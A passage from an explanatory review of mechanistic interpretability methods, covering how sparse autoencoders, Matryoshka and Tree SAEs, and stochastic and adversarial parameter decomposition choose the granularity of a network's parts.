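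The paper's formula for the cost of a merge is ambiguous because its symbol for the positions where the merged component is needed elsewhere means the positions where both members are needed. The rule for α follows only if we count the positions where either member is needed. An implementation that counted only shared positions would make every merge of two such subcomponents look worthwhile.

The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It ranks the available merges by how short a description each would give. To avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice, it then picks one at random, with the probability falling by about 18% at each step down the ranking. The top five merges together get about 63% of the probability. The algorithm merges until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped shortening the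 description.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose α by deciding how often two subcomponents should coincide before the algorithm merges them. That is easier to think about than α itself, but a researcher's judgement still sets the grain. They say they didn't sweep the setting particularly carefully and that their components may not be the best grouping. They didn't prioritise this because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses. Their results on individual subcomponents therefore depend little on α, but also provide little evidence that minimising description length gives good components.

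The grouping also misses some structure because it is based only on which subcomponents the network needs at the same position. An attention layer moves information between positions, so two parts of one mechanism may never be needed at the same position. In an induction head, for example, which helps a model continue a sequence it has seen before, the parts that search for a match and the parts that are matched could work at different positions. The algorithm would then have no basis for grouping them.

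### What the description should be of

Bushnaq and colleagues themselves raise the main objection. An SAE's description length is the number of bits needed to state a network's activations, and theirs is the number needed to state the weights that matter on an input. A short description of either may not give a short description of the computation.

Two networks could use different methods to add hours on a clock face, so that 9 plus 5 gives 2. One stores all 144 sums in a table, while the other turns each hour into an angle and adds the angles. If both end with the same activations for each answer, the same twelve latents describe those activations in the same number of bits. A dictionary for those activations could therefore be as short as possible and still not show whether a network adds or looks up the answer.

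Describing the weights reflects the computation more closely, since these two networks would have different weights. But the number of subcomponents is still an imperfect measure of complexity. A single subcomponent can contain two unrelated mechanisms that the network rarely needs at the same time. Splitting it would make the mechanisms easier to understand, but a penalty on the number of subcomponents needed for each input wouldn't encourage the split, because splitting doesn't reduce that number.

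Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions at which a subcomponent is needed. If a subcomponent is needed at s positions, its penalty is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). One subcomponent needed at 1,000 positions has a penalty of about 9,967, while two needed at 500 each have a combined penalty of about 8,969, so splitting now reduces the loss.

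Bushnaq and colleagues justify their penalty in terms of description length. Suppose we store a subcomponent's weights with limited precision. Each rounding error does some damage wherever the network uses that subcomponent, so a subcomponent that is used more often must have more precise weights to keep the total damage below the same limit. The number of bits per weight then grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula doesn't count these bits, because it leaves out the dictionary. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error, so their argument is more a rationale for something that worked than a derivation of the correct measure.

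The penalty fixes one known mismatch between the number of subcomponents and the complexity of what they do, but there may be others. A subcomponent that can be described with few numbers can still affect thousands of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to its input, so the combined effect could be complicated. The graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues draw show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the network's output from a graph alone.

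Ideally, a criterion for the right grain would also count the bits needed to describe the function each subcomponent computes. Bushnaq and colleagues consider finding a general measure of that function's simplicity an open problem.

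## The view that one dictionary should hold several grains

Choosing a width by task or by description length still gives the whole dictionary a single grain. But a network may represent both "punctuation mark" and "comma", and a researcher may need both. Some researchers want one dictionary to hold both general latents and the specific ones under them. Dorrell proved that an ordinary SAE's sparsity penalty favours breaking up such a hierarchy, so an ordinary SAE won't keep it.

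### Combining dictionaries of several sizes

In an early forum post on stitching, Bussmann and Leask built a mixed dictionary from SAEs they had trained on GPT-2 small. They started with the smallest SAE, which has 768 latents, and went through the larger ones in order of size, adding each latent whose similarity to everything collected so far was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder directions and called the result a Frankenstein SAE. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304.

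This comparison favors the mixed dictionaries because they use far more latents on each token. A Frankenstein SAE with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, while an ordinary SAE with 12,288 had an L0 of about 44. Weakening an ordinary SAE's sparsity penalty would also lower its error and raise its L0. Bussmann and Leask argued that a Frankenstein SAE's latents might still be easier to interpret than those of an ordinary SAE with an equally high L0, since each one fires on the same inputs as it did in its original, sparser SAE. They weren't sure whether a low L0 is valuable in itself. A reader of the post thought the most useful SAEs might well combine latents from SAEs of several sizes.

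A dictionary that keeps both levels must have either a higher L0, as the Frankenstein SAEs did, or worse reconstruction at the same L0. If "punctuation" and "comma" both fire on a comma, they take up two active latents where a specialised latent would take up one.

### Nested prefixes

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train a single dictionary to work at several sizes at once. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a list M of prefix sizes. A prefix of size m is the first m latents, and the largest prefix is the whole dictionary.

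For each activation x, the encoder computes the latents' values once, and BatchTopK keeps the strongest. The decoder then builds a separate reconstruction from each prefix:

x̂ₘ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here zᵢ is the value of latent i, dᵢ is its direction, and c is the decoder's constant term. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α·L_aux

The sum runs over every m in M. L_aux is a standard extra term, weighted by α, that helps revive latents that have stopped firing. If M contains only the full size, the total loss is the same as that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

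To see how this protects general latents, take a comma in a list of names. Suppose its activation is the sum of three perpendicular directions of length 1, for "punctuation", "comma" and "between names". The first prefix has room for a punctuation latent. The second adds latents for commas, periods and question marks, and the third adds narrower ones, such as commas between names. The table gives the squared error of each prefix on this token for three possible dictionaries:

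| Dictionary | First prefix | Second prefix | Third prefix | Total error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate latent for each direction | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "Comma" has absorbed "punctuation" | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| "Comma between names" has absorbed both | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The only error in an ordinary SAE's loss is the full dictionary's, which is zero in every row, so the last row does best because it is the sparsest. Under the nested loss, the first row does best. If the punctuation latent doesn't fire on commas, the first prefix has no other latent to represent them, since the comma latent comes later.

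This protection can fail when L0 is fixed. Absorption then frees an active latent for use elsewhere, and it lowers the loss if that latent removes more error than absorption adds.

### Results on language models

Bussmann and colleagues first looked at a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the one for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and also a general one that still fired on all the female words, including "Lily".

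Their main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the ordinary SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, replacing the activations with either SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions about equally.

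The Matryoshka SAE's latents also had less in common with one another. For dictionaries of 36,864 latents, meta-SAEs trained on the decoder directions explained 42% of the variance for the Matryoshka SAE and 55% for the ordinary one. This suggests that fewer of the Matryoshka SAE's latents were combinations of simpler ones.

Matryoshka SAEs beat six other designs on concept removal and targeted probe perturbation. They also did better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at every L0, and most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000. The concept removal and perturbation results are now weak evidence. Chanin's audit found that the concept removal score, at its standard setting, ranked a perfect synthetic dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and that the targeted perturbation score had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions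 matched the true ones.

Better support comes from synthetic data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, about two thirds of which belonged to trees of general and specific features. They trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs best matched the true features in direction and in when they fired, although their reconstructions were poor. No design recovered the features perfectly. Because the data contained the kind of hierarchy that nesting is meant to capture, the test shows that nesting helps when such a hierarchy exists, but not how much hierarchy a language model has.

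Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on a model trained only on chess, which let them check latents against facts about the board. The Matryoshka SAEs were about as good as other designs up to an L0 of 150 and slightly worse above it. The researchers suggest the decline may come from the model's small size, since 150 active latents is a lot for a layer with 512 activations.

The design has nonetheless spread. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Google DeepMind used a Matryoshka loss for the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, its collection for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

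### Hedging in the inner dictionaries

The first prefix is a narrow dictionary that has to reconstruct everything, which leads to hedging. Suppose half of all punctuation marks are commas, 40% are periods and 10% are question marks, and each kind adds its own perpendicular direction of length 1 to a direction they all share. If the first prefix has a single punctuation latent along the shared direction, its average squared error is 1. Pointing the latent at the average punctuation mark instead, which adds 0.5 of the comma direction, 0.4 of the period direction and 0.1 of the question mark direction, lowers the error to 0.58.

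The larger prefixes don't penalise this mixture, because later latents can correct it. The comma latent only has to add the missing half of the comma direction and subtract the other two. The full reconstruction is then exact, but neither latent quite matches its label.

In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They found far more hedging in ordinary SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, and the smallest prefix in the main Gemma experiment has 2,048 latents. Hedging is therefore likely in that prefix, though they didn't measure it in the prefixes directly. A prefix also differs from a separate narrow SAE because the losses of the larger prefixes affect its latents too.

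A faulty early latent can also cause errors at several levels, since every larger prefix reuses it. *SAE++* (2026) proves, under a simplifying linear assumption, that the same faults cause at least as much error in a Matryoshka SAE as in a design that gives each level its own directions.

Chanin and colleagues propose balancing hedging against absorption. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the right mixture could cancel out. To control the mixture, they multiply each prefix's error by a weight β. In a toy model, a parent feature was present on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children was present on 15% of those. The parent latent showed absorption without an inner prefix and hedging when trained only on the inner loss. With β at 0.25 for the inner prefix, the SAE was nearly perfect. However, the researchers started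 training from the correct solution, so the experiment tests only whether an SAE stays at that solution, not whether it can reach it.

A single weight can't suit every child. When the three children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best compromise was a weight of about 0.17. At that weight, the parent latent still showed slight hedging on the most common child and a slight gap for the rarest.

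On Gemma-2-2b, a Matryoshka SAE that gave each prefix about 0.75 of the weight of the next larger one did better than either an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, splitting and targeted perturbation, and absorption stayed low. Bussmann and colleagues had also tried giving the inner prefixes less weight, in proportion to the number of latents each one adds, and found more absorption. The two results are compatible because, with five prefixes, a fraction of 0.75 gives the smallest prefix 32% of the largest one's weight, while the proportional rule would give it about 6%, which is much closer to an ordinary SAE.

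### How much depends on the prefix sizes

A Matryoshka SAE replaces the choice of one width with the choice of several. That choice is easier if the results barely change with the sizes, and Bussmann and colleagues tested this by training variants with three, five and ten prefixes. With three, the SAE preserved the model's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption but preserved predictions much less well, and its latents were harder to interpret. They concluded that the exact number isn't critical and that five is a reasonable balance. Drawing random sizes for each batch gave results similar to or slightly worse than those from fixed sizes.

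These variants differ in the size of their smallest prefix as well as in the number of prefixes. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the smallest prefix has 8,192 latents in the three-prefix version, 2,048 in the five-prefix version and 384 in the ten-prefix version. Either difference, or both, could explain the changes in absorption.

The prefix sizes should matter for any particular concept, because the nested loss protects a general latent only from specific latents that enter at a later prefix. If "punctuation" and "comma" are both among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction includes both, so absorption adds no error at any level. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that a few prefix sizes only partly determine the order of the latents.

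The same applies to composition. In the example with three colours and three shapes, a first prefix with six places can hold the six simple latents but not the nine combinations. With nine places it can hold all the combinations, which represent each input with half as many active latents. A researcher would have to know the number of colours and shapes to choose a prefix size that keeps colour and shape in separate latents.

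Average scores may hide such effects, and they are too noisy to identify the best sizes. When Chanin tested four nested variants with three random seeds, a different variant scored best with each seed on several measures, including probing with one latent and removing a concept by silencing ten latents.

### Tying each latent to a parent

Nesting puts latents in order but doesn't record that "comma" belongs under "punctuation". To find such pairs, researchers usually look for a latent that is active almost whenever another one is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives examples where this method picks out false parents. One latent fired on 20% of tokens without any clear meaning, so it looked like the parent of many unrelated latents. Another, for words about time such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it looked like the parent of a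 latent for politics.

They therefore add a second requirement. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, and treat the probe's direction v as the true direction of the child's concept. The pair's score is

min(v·d_child, v·d_parent)

which is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the concept. The time latent points in nearly the right direction for a latent about particular times, but not for the politics latent.

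A Tree SAE builds the relation into the dictionary. Its latents are arranged in layers, and each latent after the first layer either has one parent in an earlier layer or can fire on its own. If a parent is inactive, the SAE sets its child's value to zero. The child therefore can't fire in place of its parent, which rules out full absorption between the two. Two earlier designs used similar gates. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a small SAE for breeds such as "corgi" runs only when the "dog" latent is active, and *Digging Deeper* (2026) gives each top-level latent its own set of sub-latents.

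The Tree SAE's loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, as a Matryoshka SAE does for each prefix. Cao and colleagues analyse the effect for one parent and one child with nearly perpendicular directions. Let P and C be the cosine similarities of the parent and the child with the child's concept. Leaving out a small correction, the losses are

ordinary loss ≈ 1 − P² − C²

nested loss ≈ 2 − 2P² − C²

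For perpendicular directions, P² + C² is at most 1, so the ordinary loss is the same however the two latents divide the concept, even if the parent contributes nothing. The nested loss falls as the parent's share grows. In this simplified case, it is lowest when the parent represents the whole concept, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible outcome. A parent with many different children can't align with all of them, so it should end up nearer their average.

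During training, the algorithm also moves children that haven't fired for 10 million tokens to parents with a large accumulated error per existing child. In a four-layer tree, this reduced the share of dead latents to almost zero in every layer, whereas 8% of the third layer stayed dead without it.

Cao and colleagues compared the designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar rates of absorption and splitting, both well below those of a TopK SAE. Automatic descriptions fitted their latents about equally well. The tree SAE had slightly more composition than the Matryoshka SAE but reconstructed activations better than either of the other two. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they covered different cases.

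The comparison also included the matching pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which selects latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed best but had more absorption and splitting than even the TopK SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same pattern on synthetic data, where this SAE reduced its reconstruction error by exploiting the overlap between features instead of finding the features themselves.

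To count genuine hierarchies, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 possible parents from each SAE and checked whether parent and child were both among the five latents closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than any other design. But they were designed to meet the condition the test measures, which makes the result less impressive. Some of the Tree SAE's assigned pairs still fail the test, and Cao and colleagues report that it has more dead latents overall than other SAEs.

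The tree still leaves the choice of grain to the researchers, who set the number of layers, the size of each layer and the number of latents active in each by hand. They also allow only one parent per latent, although concepts can belong to several categories. When Bussmann and colleagues traced latents through ordinary SAEs of increasing size, they often found latents with more than one plausible parent.

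### Which level to cite

In the earlier example, a model ties "leash" to dogs in general and "sled" to huskies. If a dictionary keeps both levels, silencing the "husky" latent should lower only the score for "sled", while silencing the "dog" latent should lower the score for "leash". If "husky" had absorbed "dog", silencing the "husky" latent would change both scores, and the researcher couldn't tell which level mattered.

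The level to cite is the most general one that accounts for the behaviour, and a researcher can find it by intervening on the model. One way is to replace the activation with the reconstruction from each prefix of the dictionary and look for the smallest prefix that preserves the behaviour. But small prefixes reconstruct everything less well, so a behaviour may disappear for reasons unrelated to the concept. When Bussmann and colleagues compared prefixes with separately trained SAEs of the same size and L0, the prefixes degraded the model's predictions more, and the gap was larger for smaller prefixes.

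A latent's prefix number is a poor guide to how general the latent is. A latent belongs in the first prefix if it removes a lot of error over the whole dataset, which depends on how common its concept is as well as how broad. A latent for one very common word could therefore come before a latent for chemical elements. An explanation should describe the latent and the effect of silencing it, without treating "level 1" as a property of the network.

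A second training run is a useful check, because *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same latents will recur. Hedging can also make the result of an intervention harder to interpret. If the dog latent contains part of the husky direction, silencing that latent will lower the score for "sled" too, even if the model uses only the husky feature to predict that word.

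## The view that the network's weights should set the grain

Every SAE, nested or not, learns from a network's activations, not from the weights that produce them. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as the source of splitting. A dictionary is a new network with much wider layers than the original and often a different nonlinear function, so it can represent computations that the original couldn't perform. Training can then produce many narrow latents where the original has one general mechanism. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from Goodfire, where four of these researchers work, gives the same explanation for why larger SAEs fail to converge on a single answer.

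Proponents of this view split up the weights instead. Any combination of the pieces is a set of weights that the original network could have had. If the view is right, the number of pieces is a property of the network, and a good method should find the same number however many pieces a researcher allows for.

### Splitting a weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns one list of activations into another. Parameter decomposition writes it as a sum of simpler matrices:

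W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. Given activations x, it computes the number v·x, which measures how strongly x points along the direction v, and adds u multiplied by that number to the output. A matrix of this form has rank one, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and a term in the training loss keeps Δ small.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the method looks for one in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible. For example, a toy network's first matrix might squeeze five numbers into two, when usually only one of the five is nonzero. Two subcomponents are enough to build this matrix, but most inputs would need both. With five subcomponents, one for each number, most inputs need only one. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) decomposed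 a network like this and found those five. Goodfire adds that the run had 20 subcomponents available, and that training shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts which of them each input needs. For every subcomponent and every token, it gives a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the network's output. A value of 0 means that we can remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To test the predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

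m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 whatever r is, so the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, then m equals r, and the subcomponent can be off, fully on or anything in between.

The main terms of the loss pull in opposite directions:

loss = change in the network's output + β × Σ gᵖ

The first term is large if the predictor gives low importance to a subcomponent that the network needs. The second grows with the number of subcomponents with high importance. The exponent p starts at 2 and falls to 0.4 during training, so that the sum gets closer to a simple count.

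The method has gone through three versions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which estimated importance from gradients and kept only the k most important parts on each input. Each part was as large as the whole network, so APD needed a lot of memory. It also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and researchers wouldn't know the right k for a real network. Later in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced APD with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which uses rank-one subcomponents, learned causal importances and random values of r, but they tested it only on toy networks. On language models, random values missed the most damaging combinations of removals. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from 2026, therefore also uses an optimiser to search for the values of r that change the output most. It also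 adds the penalty on frequent use described earlier.

### Why every combination of removals matters

VPD requires the output to stay the same for every choice of r. A simpler check would be to remove all the unneeded subcomponents at once and see whether the output stays the same, but this can miss subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the score for a word and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the simpler check would treat both as unneeded. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so VPD counts both as needed.

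This requirement rules out the lookup table with one component per input. On any input, the components for the other inputs are supposedly unneeded, so we should be able to leave any of them on. But each contains enough weights to produce a whole output by itself, so leaving a few of them on ruins the computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same argument to a single mechanism cut into many slices. Suppose part of a network takes a two-dimensional activation, such as the position of a clock's hour hand, and passes it on unchanged. Two subcomponents can do this, one for the horizontal part and one for the vertical part, and most inputs need both. We could replace them with twelve slices of the form vvᵀ, where the vectors v have length 1 and point in directions 15 degrees apart. An input along one of these directions needs only that slice, which reproduces it exactly. The slices therefore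 seem to halve the number of subcomponents an input needs.

However, the twelve slices add up to six times the original matrix, so the remainder has to be −5 times that matrix. For an input that lies along one slice, the output depends on what else we leave on:

| Left on besides the needed slice | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The input (correct) |
| The other eleven slices and the remainder | The input (correct) |
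| The other eleven slices | 6 times the input |
| The remainder | −4 times the input |

If we choose each r at random, the typical error is about 1.6 times the length of the input. Making the slices small enough to add up to the original matrix doesn't help, because the needed slice alone then gives only a sixth of the correct output. The two original subcomponents avoid this problem because together they leave no remainder, and neither is marked as unneeded when the input has both a horizontal and a vertical part.

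The slices also work only if the predictor picks the right one for each input, in which case it would be doing part of the network's computation. In the language model experiment described below, the predictor has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the network, so it could easily do this. Varying r prevents this, because the predictor can force a subcomponent to stay on but not to stay off.

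In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues tested a similar case by adding to the five-input toy network a matrix that passes on two numbers unchanged. A decomposition could have sliced this matrix into five subcomponents, one for each feature passing through it. According to Goodfire, SPD found only the minimum number needed to represent the matrix.

The requirement can also rule out absorption. In the earlier example, any dog raises the score for "leash" by 2, and a husky also raises the score for "sled" by 3. In an absorbed decomposition, the husky subcomponent adds both amounts, and the dog subcomponent counts as unneeded on huskies. If we leave the dog subcomponent on anyway, the score for "leash" rises by 4 instead of 2, and if we leave on only the remainder, which has to subtract the duplicate 2, the score doesn't rise at all. Only a decomposition that marks both mechanisms as needed on huskies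 gives the right score every time.

This test doesn't apply to an SAE, because a latent that doesn't fire has the value 0, so there is nothing to leave on. A subcomponent responds to the activations whether or not the network needs it. The requirement that any combination of unneeded parts can stay on is what prevents splitting. Working with weights isn't enough, since the lookup table and the twelve slices also decompose weights.

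The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another. With both sets switched on, the network should still give the right output on each input, because we could have left the extra subcomponents on anyway. A researcher could therefore start with single inputs and build up to an account of a whole task, such as closing brackets.

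### Counting the subcomponents in use

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer, 67-million-weight language model they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the weights that convert tokens to activations and back. The main run had 38,912 subcomponents, of which the network needed an average of 205 at each token.

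They then repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, meaning ones active at least once in a million tokens. If VPD split mechanisms whenever it had room, the larger runs should have had more. The number needed per token and the accuracy of the reconstruction also stayed about the same, so the larger runs hadn't improved one at the expense of the other. By contrast, for transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, the number of live latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

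The researchers report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy networks with known mechanisms and a two-layer language model trained on simple stories. The SPD paper showed something like splitting when the penalty on importance was too strong. The researchers later found that the effect largely disappeared once they stopped the multiplier m from falling below zero.

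This is the clearest case so far of a decomposition whose number of parts doesn't depend on the size of its dictionary. But the smallest run had 19,456 subcomponents, nearly three times as many as it used, so the test doesn't rule out that VPD merges mechanisms when it has too few subcomponents, as small SAEs do. The count also depends on the definition of "live". By a different measure, an average causal importance above one in a million, the main run had 9,972 live subcomponents. The fact that the count doesn't grow with the dictionary is therefore better evidence than the count.

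The number of live transcoder latents could have grown because a wider dictionary finds features that a narrower one lacks. To check this, the researchers compared output directions and counted two parts as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the narrower of two per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of the live latents had more than one match in the wider one, which suggests that many of them had split. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

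The VPD figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because subcomponents rarely match closely even between runs that differ only in their random starting weights. An output direction's best match in another such run had an average similarity of 0.48, which is below the threshold. The average was 0.81 for single-layer transcoders with their usual training. A method whose parts rarely match anything will have few double matches whether or not it splits, so the case that VPD doesn't split depends on the count and the argument about removals.

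The poor match between runs also limits what we can conclude from the stable count. When the researchers compared whole subcomponents, counting both the direction each one reads and the direction it writes, the average best match was only 0.28. It was 0.01 before training, so the runs agree to some extent, but they divide the weights in noticeably different ways. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions instead of a single correct one. If so, its weights could determine roughly how many subcomponents there are without determining which ones. Imperfect training could also explain the disagreement, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

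### Choices that remain

Researchers using VPD still choose the strength of the penalties, though they no longer set the grain through the number of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the penalty on importance as one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too strong, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the network poorly, and if it is too weak, too many subcomponents are active at once. Weakening the penalty on frequent use tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles.

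The number of parts therefore depends on at least one setting that the researchers tuned by hand. The capacity test varied only the number of available subcomponents. A similar test that varied the strength of the penalties would show whether the count stays the same over a wide range. Without one, it is hard to say how much the figure of 6,500 to 7,000 depends on the network and how much on the penalties.

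The researchers also decided in advance that each subcomponent would be a rank-one matrix. A mechanism that requires a rank-two matrix will therefore always appear as at least two subcomponents, which someone then has to group using a rule with its own setting, α. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. These could be six mechanisms or pieces of one larger mechanism. A rank-one unit can also be too coarse. Some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when v·x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

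Splitting the network into subcomponents first and grouping them into mechanisms later makes VPD's removal test stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, a researcher would remove both or neither, but VPD requires the output to stay the same when only one is missing. VPD may therefore count some mechanisms as needed even though removing them whole wouldn't change the output. The researchers don't know whether this matters much in practice, and they suggest grouping the subcomponents during training if it does.

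When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD on a forum, a reader commented that the method seems to rely on each part mattering for only a small share of tokens. The circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deceptive behaviour, might be active much more often. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are almost always in use. For instance, two subcomponents in one attention layer make the model attend to recent tokens, and the network needs them on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Both have weights in all six of the layer's attention heads (the parallel units that move information between tokens), so dividing the layer by head would have been the wrong way to isolate this behaviour.

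But the researcher conceded that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them on every token. Circuits that are always used together can't be told apart by which inputs need them. The grain that VPD finds therefore depends on the data as well as the weights, and a more varied dataset might separate mechanisms that a narrow one leaves merged.

The language model evidence also comes mainly from one network, which is tiny by current standards, and the decomposition of that network is far from exact. With only the needed subcomponents switched on, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its original training. However, when the researchers changed the inputs to each layer in the way that had caused transcoders to fail, VPD's increase in prediction loss varied by only about 0.1 between tests.

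### How much robustness is enough

No one can try every combination of removals, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how hard the adversary searches. During training, the adversary takes only three steps on each batch of text. To evaluate the finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues ran longer searches and measured the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the altered network, which is 0 when the two are identical:

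| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With random removals, the divergence was about 0.24. If the divergence is measured in the usual direction, from the original predictions, a model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens equal probability would score at most 10.8. The longest searches therefore found removals that made the network much worse than guessing, even though they removed only subcomponents that were supposed to be unneeded. The argument against splitting depends on the any-combination requirement, which holds only approximately in this decomposition.

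But complete robustness may be the wrong goal. A network in superposition may contain many more circuits than it uses on any input, and the idle ones each add a little noise. Suppose that 10,000 idle circuits each raise or lower a score by 0.001, with random signs. Their effects mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.1. An adversary that removes all the circuits with a negative effect leaves a total of about 5, which could easily change the output. To pass this test, a decomposition would have to mark thousands of idle circuits as necessary, making its explanations uselessly long.

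Bushnaq and colleagues therefore weaken the adversary during evaluation by making it use the same removals on every text in a batch. The noise differs between texts, so removals that exploit it on one text shouldn't do much damage on the rest. A real flaw in the decomposition would show up on many texts. The figures in the table come from this weaker adversary, so noise on individual texts is unlikely to account for all of the damage. The researchers think much better robustness is achievable.

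They have no exact rule for how much is enough. They suggest considering which removals a researcher might actually make, and on which inputs. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents it needs for biology and expect its other behaviour to stay the same. That choice of removals is unlikely to match one that an optimiser finds after hundreds of steps, and the edit may still be useful if it fails on a few odd inputs. This is a sensible standard for editing, but it makes faithfulness depend partly on the task, which is closer to the pragmatic view than to the original aim of having the network's weights determine its parts.

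A stricter test can make an explanation much larger. For a short mathematical expression in angle brackets, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that lead the model to predict the closing bracket. Fourteen subcomponents were enough to preserve the prediction when all the others were removed at once, but that set failed completely when an adversary chose which others to leave on. For the same prediction slightly earlier in the text, a search that included an adversary kept 162 subcomponents. The small set included important parts, since removing two of them from the original model cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, but it left out most of the computation.

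### A cut-off that varies the level of detail

Causal importance is mostly all or nothing, although subcomponents affect the output to very different degrees. Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing causal importance with a cut-off for each subcomponent, equal to the amount of accuracy a reader must be willing to lose before leaving it out of the explanation. A single decomposition could then provide a short account with only the most important subcomponents, a longer and more accurate one, or a complete one that recovers the model's full performance.

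Intermediate values of causal importance already allow a crude version of this. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 gives a loss of 2.94. Raising the threshold to 0.1 gives 2.95, and raising it to 0.5 gives 3.02. The range is narrow, partly because the researchers didn't train the predictor for this purpose.

A variable cut-off would change how many subcomponents an explanation includes, but not how narrow each one is. A Matryoshka SAE also has general latents for coarser descriptions, such as a "punctuation" latent above a "comma" latent. To get broader parts from VPD, a researcher would still have to group its subcomponents and choose how readily to merge them.

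## Whether a faithfulness score can pick the grain

Each of the five views starts from an idea of what the right parts are. A researcher could instead try to find the grain by experiment. They would train decompositions at several settings, usually dictionary sizes but possibly L0 values or numbers of subcomponents. They would then score each decomposition for faithfulness, plot the scores against the setting, and use the curve to choose a grain.

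The researcher could choose the highest point on such a curve, or the bend beyond which larger settings add little. They could set a minimum score and take the smallest setting that reaches it. Or they could set a limit, such as the number of latents they have time to read, and take the setting with the best score within it.

### Three scores

Variance explained measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations:

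variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

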